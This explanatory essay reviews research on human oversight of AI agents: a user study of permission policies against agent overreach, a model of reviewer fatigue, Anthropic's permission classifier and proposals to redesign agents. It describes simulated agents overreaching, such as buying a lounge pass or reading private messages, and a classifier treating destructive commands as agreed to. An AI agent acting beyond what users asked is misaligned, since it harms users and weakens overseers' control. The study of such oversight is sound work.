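A user could avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

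One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions run and asked about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
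|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| An AI model, which asked about doubtful actions | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action. They also blocked about 15 points less than the AI-assisted group, but this difference was not statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

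The rules themselves did little harm because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to decide later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have stopped every overreach action without blocking anything useful, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Their choice was understandable, since they could not have known when they set the rule that "never" would block nothing useful.

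Why the rule-writers then approved so much is less clear. People who strongly objected to an action may have chosen "never", leaving more willing people to see the prompts, but this explains little of the difference. If the rule-writers had blocked 60% of all overreach, as the first group did, they would have approved about 42% of the prompts that remained after "never" rules blocked 31 actions. Instead, they approved 67%. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, although Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

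The AI-assisted group's result does not support the idea that fewer and better prompts restore attention. Removing eight harmless prompts raised the share that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%, but people who saw the remaining 10 blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw all 18. The difference could be due to chance. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may also be too few to tire anyone, so a longer experiment might have found a benefit.

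Approving overreach was also not always a mistake. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the call. The study used imaginary money and messages. Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the original random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

### Could asking less be safer?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse with each request beyond a certain number. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. After that, her reliability is:

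reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − C), but never below 0.2

The agent's guard, a program that scores the risk of each action, decides which actions to show the reviewer. Any dangerous action that it does not show her goes ahead. With a capacity of 25, she catches half of the dangerous actions by her 50th request and only a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Each approval request gives a reviewer a chance to stop a dangerous action, but also makes her less attentive to later requests. Suppose she catches 60% of the dangerous actions she is asked about, the next action has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and she will later be asked about four dangerous actions. Asking about the next action stops 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 dangerous actions on average. If asking also lowers her catch rate by two percentage points for each of the four later actions, she misses 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 more of them on average,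 so it would be better not to ask. If the next action had a 50% chance of being dangerous, asking would stop 0.30 dangerous actions on average and would be worthwhile.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The table gives the share of actions that a person should be asked to approve so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through | If the agent asks about everything |
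|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about all actions is less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. But this result comes from a model, not a study of people. Turan chose the shape and speed of the decline, and says that the result follows from that choice. Turan also labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work, so the best percentages would not carry over to ordinary work.

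People can disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labelled 87 of them safe in the "pragmatic" role and 45 safe in the "cautious" role. Real reviewers may disagree more or less than this, but a guard tuned to one person's idea of risk could prompt another for approval far too often.

Anthropic's testers who had seen more prompts caught fewer dangerous commands, which gives the model some support. But the model's reviewer starts out perfect, and the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If programmers at work did equally poorly, a system that asked them rarely enough to keep them fresh would still let most dangerous commands through. Catching most of them would also require changing something about the request or who reviews it.

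### Automate the review or redesign the agent?

Anthropic favours automating routine review. Its usage data show that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, which suggests that the realistic alternative is often no review at all. A classifier that stops most dangerous commands is an improvement for those users. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

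Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, instead propose redesigning agents to support the overseer's judgement and skill. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats auditing, live monitoring and steering as parts of oversight. The Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents* summarises that work and explains that approval prompts and pause buttons work only when users can recognise a mistake and step in before its consequences spread.

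Both sides therefore doubt that clicking through individual prompts keeps people in control, but they disagree about where human effort should go instead. Supporters of automation want to save it for rare, important decisions. Critics object that people may then lose the knowledge they need to make those decisions well. Wu and colleagues cite an old argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures. This is a real concern for someone who has stopped following what an agent does, but approving hundreds of harmless commands without reading them also provides little useful practice.

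The classifier's mistakes suggest that human judgement might be most useful for clarifying what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. She knows what she meant, even if she could not have judged the command, so the agent could ask her in plain words before it begins.

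*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how developers already do some of their supervising before work starts, by revising plans with agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

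Plain questions about intent may still not be enough. Participants in Yan's trial read plain descriptions of each action and knew which tasks they had assigned, yet even the group that blocked the most overreach approved 40% of it. A fair test of the redesign would give some programmers ordinary prompts and others questions about their intentions, plant a few dangerous actions in both groups' work, and count both the dangerous actions each group stopped and the safe ones it refused. The test would have to run for months and include some sessions without the classifier to settle the argument about skill.
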